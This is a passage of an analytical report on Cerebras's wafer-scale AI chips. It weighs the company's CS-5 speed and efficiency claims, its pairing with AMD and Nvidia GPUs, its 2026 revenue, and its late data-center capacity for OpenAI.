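The CS-5 can't reach these speeds just by raising the present chip's clock again, since that would require another doubling of its power. Memory will probably limit the new chip too. Cerebras's first chip held 18 gigabytes, its second 40 and its third only 44, because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking, according to Xie and colleagues. The standard version of TSMC's 3-nanometer process makes SRAM no smaller than the 5-nanometer process that Cerebras uses now, so adding more would take area away from the cores.

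If the CS-5 had the same memory and 2-microsecond delay as the CS-4, moving data between wafers would take 80 microseconds per token for a model spread over 40 wafers. Generating 5,000 tokens per second allows 200 microseconds per token, which would leave 120 for all the computing. Speculative decoding would loosen that limit, so the goal is demanding but doesn't conflict with anything known about the hardware.

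The CS-6 is meant to solve the memory problem by stacking DRAM, a denser type of memory, on the wafer. Cerebras says it began this work in 2024 but gave no launch date in its August plans. Xie and colleagues doubt the timetable and feasibility because bonding two whole wafers creates difficult heat and mechanical stress problems. The 2027 speed target does not depend on the CS-6.

### Testing "four times faster"

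According to the launch figures, the CS-4 reaches 4,400 tokens per second and is supposed to be up to twice as fast as the CS-3, which implies a CS-3 speed of 2,200. Four times that speed is 8,800, which the CS-5 would exceed, while a fourfold gain over the CS-4 would require 17,600.

The implied figure isn't a measurement, however, and published CS-3 results include speeds both above and below it. Cerebras advertised 3,000 tokens per second on GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, and TechIntelPro's *Cerebras and Core42 Launch OpenAI’s gpt-oss-120B at Record Speeds in 2025* (2025) reported that Artificial Analysis had verified it. A year later, Artificial Analysis measured 1,851 tokens per second. It has since made 10,000-token prompts its standard test, which may explain part of the drop, and heavier use of the service may explain more.

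| Model | Starting speed (tokens per second) | Four times that | CS-5 goal | Goal compared with start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,851 (CS-3, measured in August 2026) | 7,404 | 10,000 | 5.4 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2,200 (CS-3, implied) | 8,800 | 10,000 | 4.5 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3,000 (CS-3, advertised in August 2025) | 12,000 | 10,000 | 3.3 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,400 (CS-4, advertised) | 17,600 | 10,000 | 2.3 times |
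| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 (advertised in August 2026) | 3,000 | 5,000 | 6.7 times |

The CS-5 goal is well over four times the CS-3's measured speed, but this compares a best case for the new machine with ordinary service on the old one. If CS-5 customers got the same fraction of the advertised speed as CS-3 customers did (1,851 of 3,000 tokens per second, or 62%), they would see about 6,200 tokens per second, 3.3 times the measured figure. The fairest forecast is therefore that the CS-5 will be between three and five times as fast as the CS-3, assuming Cerebras meets its goal.

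The last row covers the kind of model that OpenAI's customers pay for. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a Cerebras post published five days before the CS-4 launch, lists speeds of up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably on CS-3s. Cerebras names the same model in its 5,000-token goal. Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 tokens per second on the most advanced models and put the CS-3 at 2,000, though the latter figure is well above what Cerebras was offering on Sol.

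Comparing speeds on different models would make the gain look much larger. Going from 750 tokens per second on Sol to 10,000 on GPT-OSS-120B is a thirteenfold increase, about twice the gain Cerebras is targeting on Sol.

### Why faster answers need not mean more answers per megawatt

A CS-4 wafer that serves the same number of users twice as fast as a CS-3 also uses twice the power, so it produces about the same amount of text per megawatt. Yet Cerebras advertises up to 10 times the CS-3's throughput per watt.

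One possible explanation is that Cerebras compared the two systems at the same speed per user. Suppose, with invented timings, that a CS-3 wafer takes 400 microseconds per round of tokens, plus 10 for each user it serves. A CS-4 wafer takes 200 microseconds, plus 5 per user, and uses twice the power.

| Speed promised to each user | Users per CS-3 wafer | Users per CS-4 wafer | CS-4's advantage per watt |
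|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens per second | 160 | 360 | 1.1 times |
| 2,000 tokens per second | 10 | 60 | 3 times |
| 2,300 tokens per second | 3 | 46 | 7.7 times |

The CS-3 can serve very few users near its top speed, so almost any faster machine looks far more efficient there. The advantage nearly disappears at low speeds. If Cerebras used the CS-4 to promise 4,000 tokens per second instead of 2,000, each wafer would again serve 10 users, with no gain per watt. The wafer's memory could also limit the real gain, because it is still 44 gigabytes and may not have room for so many conversations.

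Cerebras attributes the tenfold figure to "internal benchmarking and projections", so at least part of it is a forecast. It also applies the figure to the CS-4 "solution", which may include other companies' chips. Cerebras is comparing the CS-4 with the CS-3, so its rivals' power use is irrelevant to the claim. The Next Web nevertheless suggested that the claim was plausible because a CS-4 rack draws about half as much power as comparable AMD and Nvidia racks.

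Cerebras's goal of 3 million tokens per second per megawatt for the CS-5 would be a large improvement. Xie and colleagues estimate that a megawatt of CS-3s could serve about 256 requests at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each request ran at 1,000 tokens per second, the total would be 256,000 tokens per second, about a twelfth of the CS-5 goal.

### What pairing with GPUs adds

The gain from disaggregated inference has better evidence behind it. AMD and Cerebras first promised a gain of up to five times in July 2026, a figure that came from modeling, according to a footnote in AMD's announcement (2026). The companies compared a combination of AMD's Helios racks and Cerebras wafers with Cerebras wafers alone, running the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.6 at a similar speed per user.

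In November, Cerebras reported the same fivefold gain in throughput per megawatt from a working service, with no loss of writing speed. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes how the company moved the reading of prompts for GPT-OSS-120B from CS-3s to AMD GPUs on November 14. Cerebras made the measurement itself, on one model and over a few hours, but it used real customers' requests.

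A gain that large suggests that the wafers had been using most of their capacity to read prompts. If reading prompts took 80% of a wafer's time, removing that work would leave five times as much time for writing responses. The GPUs also use power, so the share of time spent on prompts was probably even higher. The gain therefore depends on the kind of work. An AI coding tool that sends long files and gets short edits back could benefit far more than a chatbot that writes long answers to short questions.

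GPUs are suited to reading prompts because this takes a lot of arithmetic, and the wafer is weaker at arithmetic than its advertised figures suggest. Cerebras rates each CS-4 wafer at 250 petaflops (quadrillion calculations per second), but that includes calculations the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero. Without them, the figure is 25 petaflops, according to ServerNews. A single Rubin GPU can do 35 petaflops, though with less precise numbers.

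Both results compare the combination with Cerebras systems working alone, so they do not show that it produces more tokens per megawatt than GPUs working alone at an ordinary speed. Talpade wrote that Cerebras planned to use the method across hundreds of megawatts by the end of 2027, and put the company's planned data-center capacity at 700 megawatts, up from the 600 it announced in August.

If GPUs raise throughput fivefold, the wafers need only a further fourfold gain to reach the twentyfold target. But the GPUs then use some of each megawatt, and an operator has to decide in advance how many of each machine to buy. Xie and colleagues warn that the best ratio changes with customers' habits, while the hardware stays in place for five years or more. In its own partnership with Cerebras, NVIDIA (2026) says operators can move its GPUs between prompts and other work as demand shifts. That only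 partly solves the problem, because the wafers can't switch jobs as easily.

### The case for GPUs and Cerebras's reply

GPUs are much better at serving many people cheaply. A customer could buy five Nvidia GB300 racks for the price of 24 CS-3s, according to Xie and colleagues. The 24 CS-3s would hold about 1 terabyte of data in their wafers, while the five racks would hold about 100 terabytes. With DeepSeek V4 Pro loaded, the 24 wafers would have little room left for conversations, but each rack would still have over 19 terabytes free.

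SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* recorded 38,497 tokens per second from one AMD GPU running GPT-OSS-120B when each user received 50 tokens per second. The cost was about 1.1 cents per million tokens. The total probably includes prompt tokens, because otherwise one GPU would be serving 770 people at once. Even so, the result shows how cheap tokens become when users accept slower output.

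Cerebras argues that its speed is worth the price. In a 2025 post, it said its GPT-OSS-120B service was 16 times as fast as the median GPU cloud for less than twice the cost, which it presented as 8.4 times the speed per dollar. That is a good deal for someone waiting for an answer, but it matters little to a company that processes documents overnight and wants the most tokens for its money.

Some customers pay extra for speed. Anthropic charged six times its normal price for a version of its Opus 4.6 model that was up to 2.5 times as fast, and in April 2026 SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its own AI budget on the faster version. Nvidia has also invested in speed, making a deal in December 2025 to license technology from Groq, which, like Cerebras, builds chips around SRAM. Xie and colleagues put the deal's value to Nvidia at $20 billion or more.

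Cerebras has now shown that it can run very large models quickly, and the remaining objection is cost. In mid-May 2026, Xie and colleagues noted that the largest model on Cerebras's public service had 355 billion weights, and that the company had never offered the popular models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 there. Days later, Cerebras began serving Kimi K2.6 to businesses. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis measured it at 981 tokens per second, 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest GPU cloud. GPT-5.6 Sol followed in August. Xie and colleagues put the minimum for running DeepSeek V4 Pro with a million tokens of context at about 20 systems. A megawatt's worth is about 40 systems and would cost more than $20 million.

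Cerebras counters that GPUs have hidden drawbacks of their own. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs needs about 5,000 internal cables to move 260 terabytes a second between chips, while a single CS-4 wafer moves more than 200 times as much internally. Xie and colleagues object that such comparisons set traffic inside one chip against traffic between chips. GPUs have the advantage between machines, where each Blackwell GPU can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with the outside, compared with 150 for a CS-3 wafer. Cerebras needs less external bandwidth because it keeps each layer's heavy traffic on one wafer and sends only small intermediate results to the next.

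GPUs can also run faster than they do on the usual cloud services. On Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, TensorFeed lists 2,522 tokens per second for Cerebras and 1,038 for Nvidia's Blackwell, which makes Cerebras only 2.4 times as fast. Nvidia has since released TileRT, software for reaching high speeds when serving few users. Xie and colleagues think such software can bring GPUs close to the limit of their memory bandwidth, but that GPUs still can't match chips that rely on SRAM alone.

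In its August listing, Artificial Analysis scored Cerebras's GPT-OSS-120B service at 87% of the accuracy of a reference version, while several slower services scored 97% or more. Cerebras had tied for first place on a mathematics test in 2025, so the gap may come from particular settings or tasks. Closing it could make the service slower if that required more precise arithmetic or different settings.

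## What has been delivered so far

Cerebras probably had about 64 to 85 megawatts of cloud capacity running in the third quarter of 2026, which is 11% to 14% of its target for the end of 2027. This estimate is based on the company's revenue, because in August it reported live and contracted capacity only as a combined total. Cerebras was behind schedule on the first capacity it owed OpenAI.

### Revenue by quarter

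Cerebras's cloud revenue rose in each of the first three quarters of 2026, but more slowly each time. The third-quarter split comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026), and that quarter's core revenue comes from Wheatley.

| 2026 | Cloud and other services | Hardware | Total revenue | Core revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $82.8 million | $110.6 million | $193.4 million | $191.3 million |
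| Second quarter | $126.0 million | $54.1 million | $180.1 million | $209.9 million |
| Third quarter | $141.9 million | $68.9 million | $210.8 million | $230.9 million |
| Fourth quarter (company forecast) | About the same | — | — | $310 million to $330 million |

Cloud revenue grew by 52% in the second quarter and 13% in the third. Third-quarter cloud revenue was up 265% from a year earlier, but most of that growth came before July.

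Cerebras forecast that cloud revenue would stay flat in the fourth quarter while total revenue rose by $79 million to $99 million from the third. The whole increase would have to come from hardware, so hardware sales would roughly double. The new forecast was roughly $50 million higher than the company's August guidance, which had implied core revenue of about $270 million for the quarter.

The late data centers are the most likely reason for the difference. Cerebras already had more cloud customers than it could serve, so its cloud revenue grows mainly when a new site opens. Credits owed to OpenAI for late delivery would also reduce that revenue slightly. Hardware customers usually put the machines in their own buildings, so Cerebras can sell to them without waiting for a landlord. It has probably sold some machines meant for its own cloud that it couldn't yet install. According to Wheatley,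 Feldman gave analysts another reason: long waits and rising prices for GPUs were sending hardware buyers to Cerebras.

The data-center costs that Cerebras bills to customers also suggest that little new capacity opened over the summer. In August the company expected these costs to grow significantly, but they rose only from $14.5 million in the second quarter to about $16.3 million in the third. The third-quarter figure is an estimate based on the difference between total and core revenue, after allowing for a $36.4 million accounting charge for customer warrants.

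### The late capacity for OpenAI

Cerebras disclosed in its quarterly filing of November 12 that service credits to OpenAI for late delivery had begun to accrue on October 1, 2026. This is before any adjustment for delays that the contract excuses, so the company may owe less, or nothing for some of the period.

Cerebras also estimated that the capacity OpenAI could become entitled to cancel during 2026 is less than 5% of OpenAI's total commitment. That means less than 37.5 of the 750 megawatts if Cerebras measured the commitment in power, or less than about $1 billion if it used money. The estimate covers only 2026. OpenAI can't cancel a tranche until it has been late for some time, so one due in November or December might not become cancellable until 2027.

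Cerebras has said that the delays could continue into parts of 2027, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *'Shouldn't be allowed to talk in public'*, a Fortune report on a December 7 conference interview with Feldman.

According to press reports, the contract requires 250 megawatts by the end of 2026. Given the forecast of flat cloud revenue in the fourth quarter, Cerebras is very unlikely to have had that much running before late December. The forecast doesn't completely rule out meeting the deadline, because a large site that opened in the last days of the year would add almost nothing to the quarter's revenue.

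### Buildings or chips

Feldman told the Fortune conference that the industry was "mostly constrained by data centers at this minute", and that turbines and electrical switches were also in short supply. Some projects in Wyoming were so short of electricians that builders were flying them in from Denver. Naveen Rao, who runs the chip startup Unconventional AI, added on the same stage that a finished data center might still not get power when its owner switches it on.

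Cerebras's accounts mostly support Feldman. The company planned to double its hardware sales in one quarter, which it could hardly have done if it were short of chips. Its spending on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 was about three times as high as a year earlier, so it was buying or building equipment quickly. Dina reported the same shortage of space in June, more than three months before the credits began, so Feldman isn't making excuses after the fact.

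The accounts don't show who is responsible for the late buildings. A one-sentence Sina Finance news item attributed the delay to data-center capacity contracts, which could mean that landlords handed over space late or that Cerebras signed for it late. The second is plausible, because Cerebras agreed to OpenAI's dates in December 2025 but, by Feldman's account, signed for its 600 megawatts only from January onward. A developer that starts refitting a building in the spring has little time to finish by the autumn. If late signing caused much of the delay, the problem should ease in 2027, because Cerebras now has most of its leases. Delays caused by construction would continue.

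Local opposition could slow some projects further. Feldman complained that warnings about AI from people in his own industry had turned communities against data centers. Cerebras is due to rent one in a small Texas town, and Feldman said he phoned the mayor and offered to have the builder drop the project if the town didn't want it. The mayor wanted it, and Feldman then asked the builder to pay for a high-school football field and ten years of the school's electricity.

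### Estimating live capacity

OpenAI pays for capacity once Cerebras delivers it, so its payments give an idea of how much it has:

1. OpenAI supplied 34% of third-quarter revenue of $210.8 million, or about $72 million. That is $287 million a year.
2. The contract is worth about $20 billion for 750 megawatts, or $26.7 million per megawatt over its life.
3. If each tranche runs for four years, OpenAI pays $6.7 million per megawatt per year.
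4. Dividing $287 million by $6.7 million gives 43 megawatts.

The contract allows tranches of three years as well as four. With three-year tranches, the yearly price rises to $8.9 million per megawatt, and the same revenue corresponds to only 32 megawatts. OpenAI can extend a tranche to five years, but it would presumably pay extra for the added time, so the yearly price shouldn't change much.

Two accounting items distort the result. Cerebras has to deduct the value of OpenAI's warrant from revenue gradually, so OpenAI pays more than Cerebras books as revenue. The reimbursed data-center costs have the opposite effect, because they count as revenue but don't pay for computing. The table shows the estimate with each correction at its largest, assuming that the entire $36.4 million warrant charge and all $16.3 million in reimbursed costs belonged to OpenAI.

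| Correction | OpenAI's quarterly payments for computing | Three-year tranches | Four-year tranches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $72 million | 32 MW | 43 MW |
| Subtract all reimbursed costs | $55 million | 25 MW | 33 MW |
| Add back the whole warrant charge | $108 million | 49 MW | 65 MW |
| Both | $92 million | 41 MW | 55 MW |

The extremes are unlikely. AWS also has a warrant, and in the second quarter only 37% of the warrant charge was charged against cloud revenue, where most of OpenAI's business is. If the same share applied in the third quarter and all of it was OpenAI's, the two corrections would nearly cancel out, leaving 31 to 41 megawatts. It is also unclear whether the $20 billion includes reimbursed costs. If it does, Cerebras charges less for the computing itself, and the same payments would buy more megawatts.

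These figures are quarterly averages, so a site that opened in mid-September would barely affect them. Any hardware that OpenAI bought outright would make its cloud capacity look too large.

OpenAI supplied about half of the cloud revenue. If the other cloud customers paid the same price per megawatt as OpenAI, the full $141.9 million in cloud revenue would correspond to 64 to 85 megawatts. The true figure could be lower, since smaller customers probably pay more for the same capacity and "cloud and other services" includes some work that uses no data center. Cerebras sold some of the machines and now rents them back.

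The balance sheet allows two crude checks for the first half of 2026. Cloud revenue averaged $104 million a quarter in that period, and the same method gives 47 to 63 megawatts.

- Cerebras recorded $42.6 million of depreciation and amortization (the yearly wearing-out of its assets, for accounting purposes) in those six months. If its equipment lasts five years, about $430 million worth was in use. At the earlier ceiling of $16 million to $18 million per megawatt for computers, that is about 24 to 27 megawatts, and at half that cost about 50. Rented machines would come on top.
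- The $569 million of lease liabilities at the end of June covers only space that Cerebras had already received. At the rent it agreed for Alabama, over ten years and discounted at 8% a year, that would cover about 31 megawatts. At half the rent it would cover 62.

Neither check is precise, because the equipment figure includes laboratories and offices, and partly paid-off leases cover more space than the liability suggests. But both suggest tens of megawatts, not hundreds. The second is more informative because it includes space that landlords have handed over, whether or not machines are running there. Even if the target counts such space, Cerebras was apparently far from 600 megawatts in June.

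### What 2027 would require

To have 600 megawatts running by the end of 2027, Cerebras would need to add 515 to 536 megawatts to its third-quarter total. If the flat cloud forecast means that little capacity opens before January, Cerebras would have to add about 130 megawatts in each quarter of 2027. That is at least five times as much as in its best quarter so far, the second of 2026, when the growth in cloud revenue corresponded to 19 to 26 megawatts.

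The plan to triple revenue in 2027 is also steep, though less so. In November, Cerebras raised its forecast for 2026 core revenue to between $940 million and $960 million. Triple that is about $2.85 billion, up from $2.6 billion under the August forecast. Analysts expect about $3 billion, according to Prior.

Core revenue grew by about 10% in both the second and third quarters. Cerebras forecasts growth of 34% to 43% in the fourth quarter. If core revenue reaches $320 million, the middle of that forecast, it would then have to grow by about 35% in each quarter of 2027 to total $2.85 billion for the year, and would exceed $1 billion in the last quarter.

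The number of megawatts Cerebras needs to triple its revenue depends on its hardware sales. If hardware brings in $700 million in 2027, close to its expected fourth-quarter rate, the cloud would have to bring in $2.15 billion. At the OpenAI price, that requires an average of 242 to 323 megawatts over the year. If capacity rose steadily from its third-quarter level, it would reach about 420 to 560 megawatts by December 2027. If hardware brought in twice as much, capacity would need to reach only about 260 to 350 megawatts, so Cerebras could triple its revenue with barely half of its 600 megawatts running.

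That makes the revenue plan easier to believe than a forecast of 600 megawatts in operation, but it also makes the plan a poor test of the capacity target. Cloud revenue alone would be a better test in 2027.

### How other builders have done

"I'm not aware of any data center project that's running on time," Feldman said in December. His own company is late, so he has an interest in saying so. Builders don't publish their on-time records in any standard form, but the well-known cases from 2025 suggest he was exaggerating only slightly.

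In November 2025, CoreWeave, whose GPU rental business is much larger than Cerebras's wafer rental business, cut its revenue forecast for the year because a developer was late with a data center. The new forecast was $5.05 billion to $5.15 billion, about 3% lower at the midpoint. The customer agreed to a later delivery date, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract. A month later, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved the completion of some data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of labor and material shortages. Oracle replied that no site it needed for its contractual commitments was late.

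Large projects can also be built quickly. The developer Crusoe started building OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024 and had the first two buildings running by September 2025, about 15 months later. At that speed, a site started in September 2026 could open just before the end of 2027. But Abilene had some of the richest backers in the industry, and Cerebras needs many sites in several countries to go well at once.

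Spreading its compute across smaller sites should at least keep a single failure from ruining Cerebras's plan, but it doesn't protect against delays that affect every site, such as a shortage of transformers. If Cerebras had 85 megawatts running on January 1, 2027, and had scheduled the other 515 evenly over the next twelve months, a three-month delay at every site would leave it with 471 megawatts at the end of the year. A six-month delay would leave it with 343.

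CoreWeave's experience is more encouraging financially. OpenAI may also prefer late capacity to none, in which case delays would cost Cerebras some credits and several months of fees, but it would keep the contract.

### The news of early December

The partnership that Cerebras and Nvidia announced on December 1 does little for the capacity target. Lichtenberg describes it in the Fortune interview report as a multiyear strategic collaboration. Prior says Nvidia's Dynamo software will coordinate the two companies' machines. The combination could produce more text per megawatt, but it still needs space and power. Prior suggests that Nvidia would rather supply half of the hardware for a customer's AI agents than lose the whole job to a rival. On the same day, Amazon, another Cerebras partner, announced a competing inference chip of its own, the Trainium3SR.

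The other news was about OpenAI's revenue and fundraising, not cuts to its orders. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed its sales target as demand from businesses and consumers slowed. A source told CNBC that OpenAI still considered its broader trends strong. A few days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had lowered its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion.

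Cerebras's shares fell 18% on December 4, but the fall seems only partly specific to Cerebras. Investors were also reacting to a report that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for its quarterly filing. CoreWeave fell 12%, its competitors Nebius and Iren 11% each, and AMD and Broadcom about 8%. Cerebras still fell further than any of these companies, which is consistent with its unusual dependence on one customer.

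OpenAI can easily pay for what it has received. Its Cerebras bill of $287 million a year is about 0.6% of its $50 billion annualized revenue. Any difficulty would come with the much larger tranches due in 2027 and 2028, and nothing in the December reports indicates that OpenAI has tried to reduce them.

### Two readings of the same record

Optimists can point out that Cerebras's short-term revenue forecasts have so far been cautious. In June it forecast core revenue of about $194 million for the second quarter, according to Quartz, and it reported $209.9 million. In August it forecast $214 million to $216 million for the third quarter and reported $230.9 million. It raised its full-year forecast twice, from an initial $855 million to $865 million. Its third-quarter core operating margin was −14%, better than the −24% or so it had expected. In the optimists' view, demand is strong and the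 missing buildings only postpone revenue. Prior counts 11 analysts, whose average share price target was $210.18, about twice the closing price on December 4.

BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras slumps as mixed quarterly results test AI growth narrative* (2026) reported that Cerebras's shares fell more than 18% before the market opened on August 13 because the company had missed some estimates, even though its cloud business was growing fast. The November results gave investors more reasons for doubt. Total revenue was slightly below analysts' expectations, quarterly cloud growth had slowed from 52% to 13%, and the company lost 67 cents a share by standard accounting. The profit that Reuters reported for the same quarter must be an adjusted figure. Interest on the money from the stock listing probably contributed a lot to it, since the core operating result was still a loss.

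Cerebras's signed business rose from about $25 billion to $26 billion during the quarter that ended on September 30, but the $26 billion probably leaves out its Microsoft agreement, which Feldman said the company had signed about a month before the November 12 call. This weakens Wheatley's complaint that such a small rise suggests Cerebras's recent deals, including ones with AWS and Oracle, are small.

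The two sides are largely looking at different forecasts. Cerebras has beaten its revenue forecasts partly through hardware sales, which don't depend on its landlords. The OpenAI contract is its only publicly known test of delivering large amounts of cloud capacity by a fixed date, and Cerebras is behind schedule on it. That makes the OpenAI contract a better guide to the 600-megawatt target than the revenue record.

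Cerebras will report its fourth-quarter results early in 2027, but it has told investors to expect little from the cloud in them, so the first quarter of 2027 will be a better test. If cloud revenue is still flat then, Cerebras will need to bring more than 170 megawatts into service in each of the three remaining quarters.
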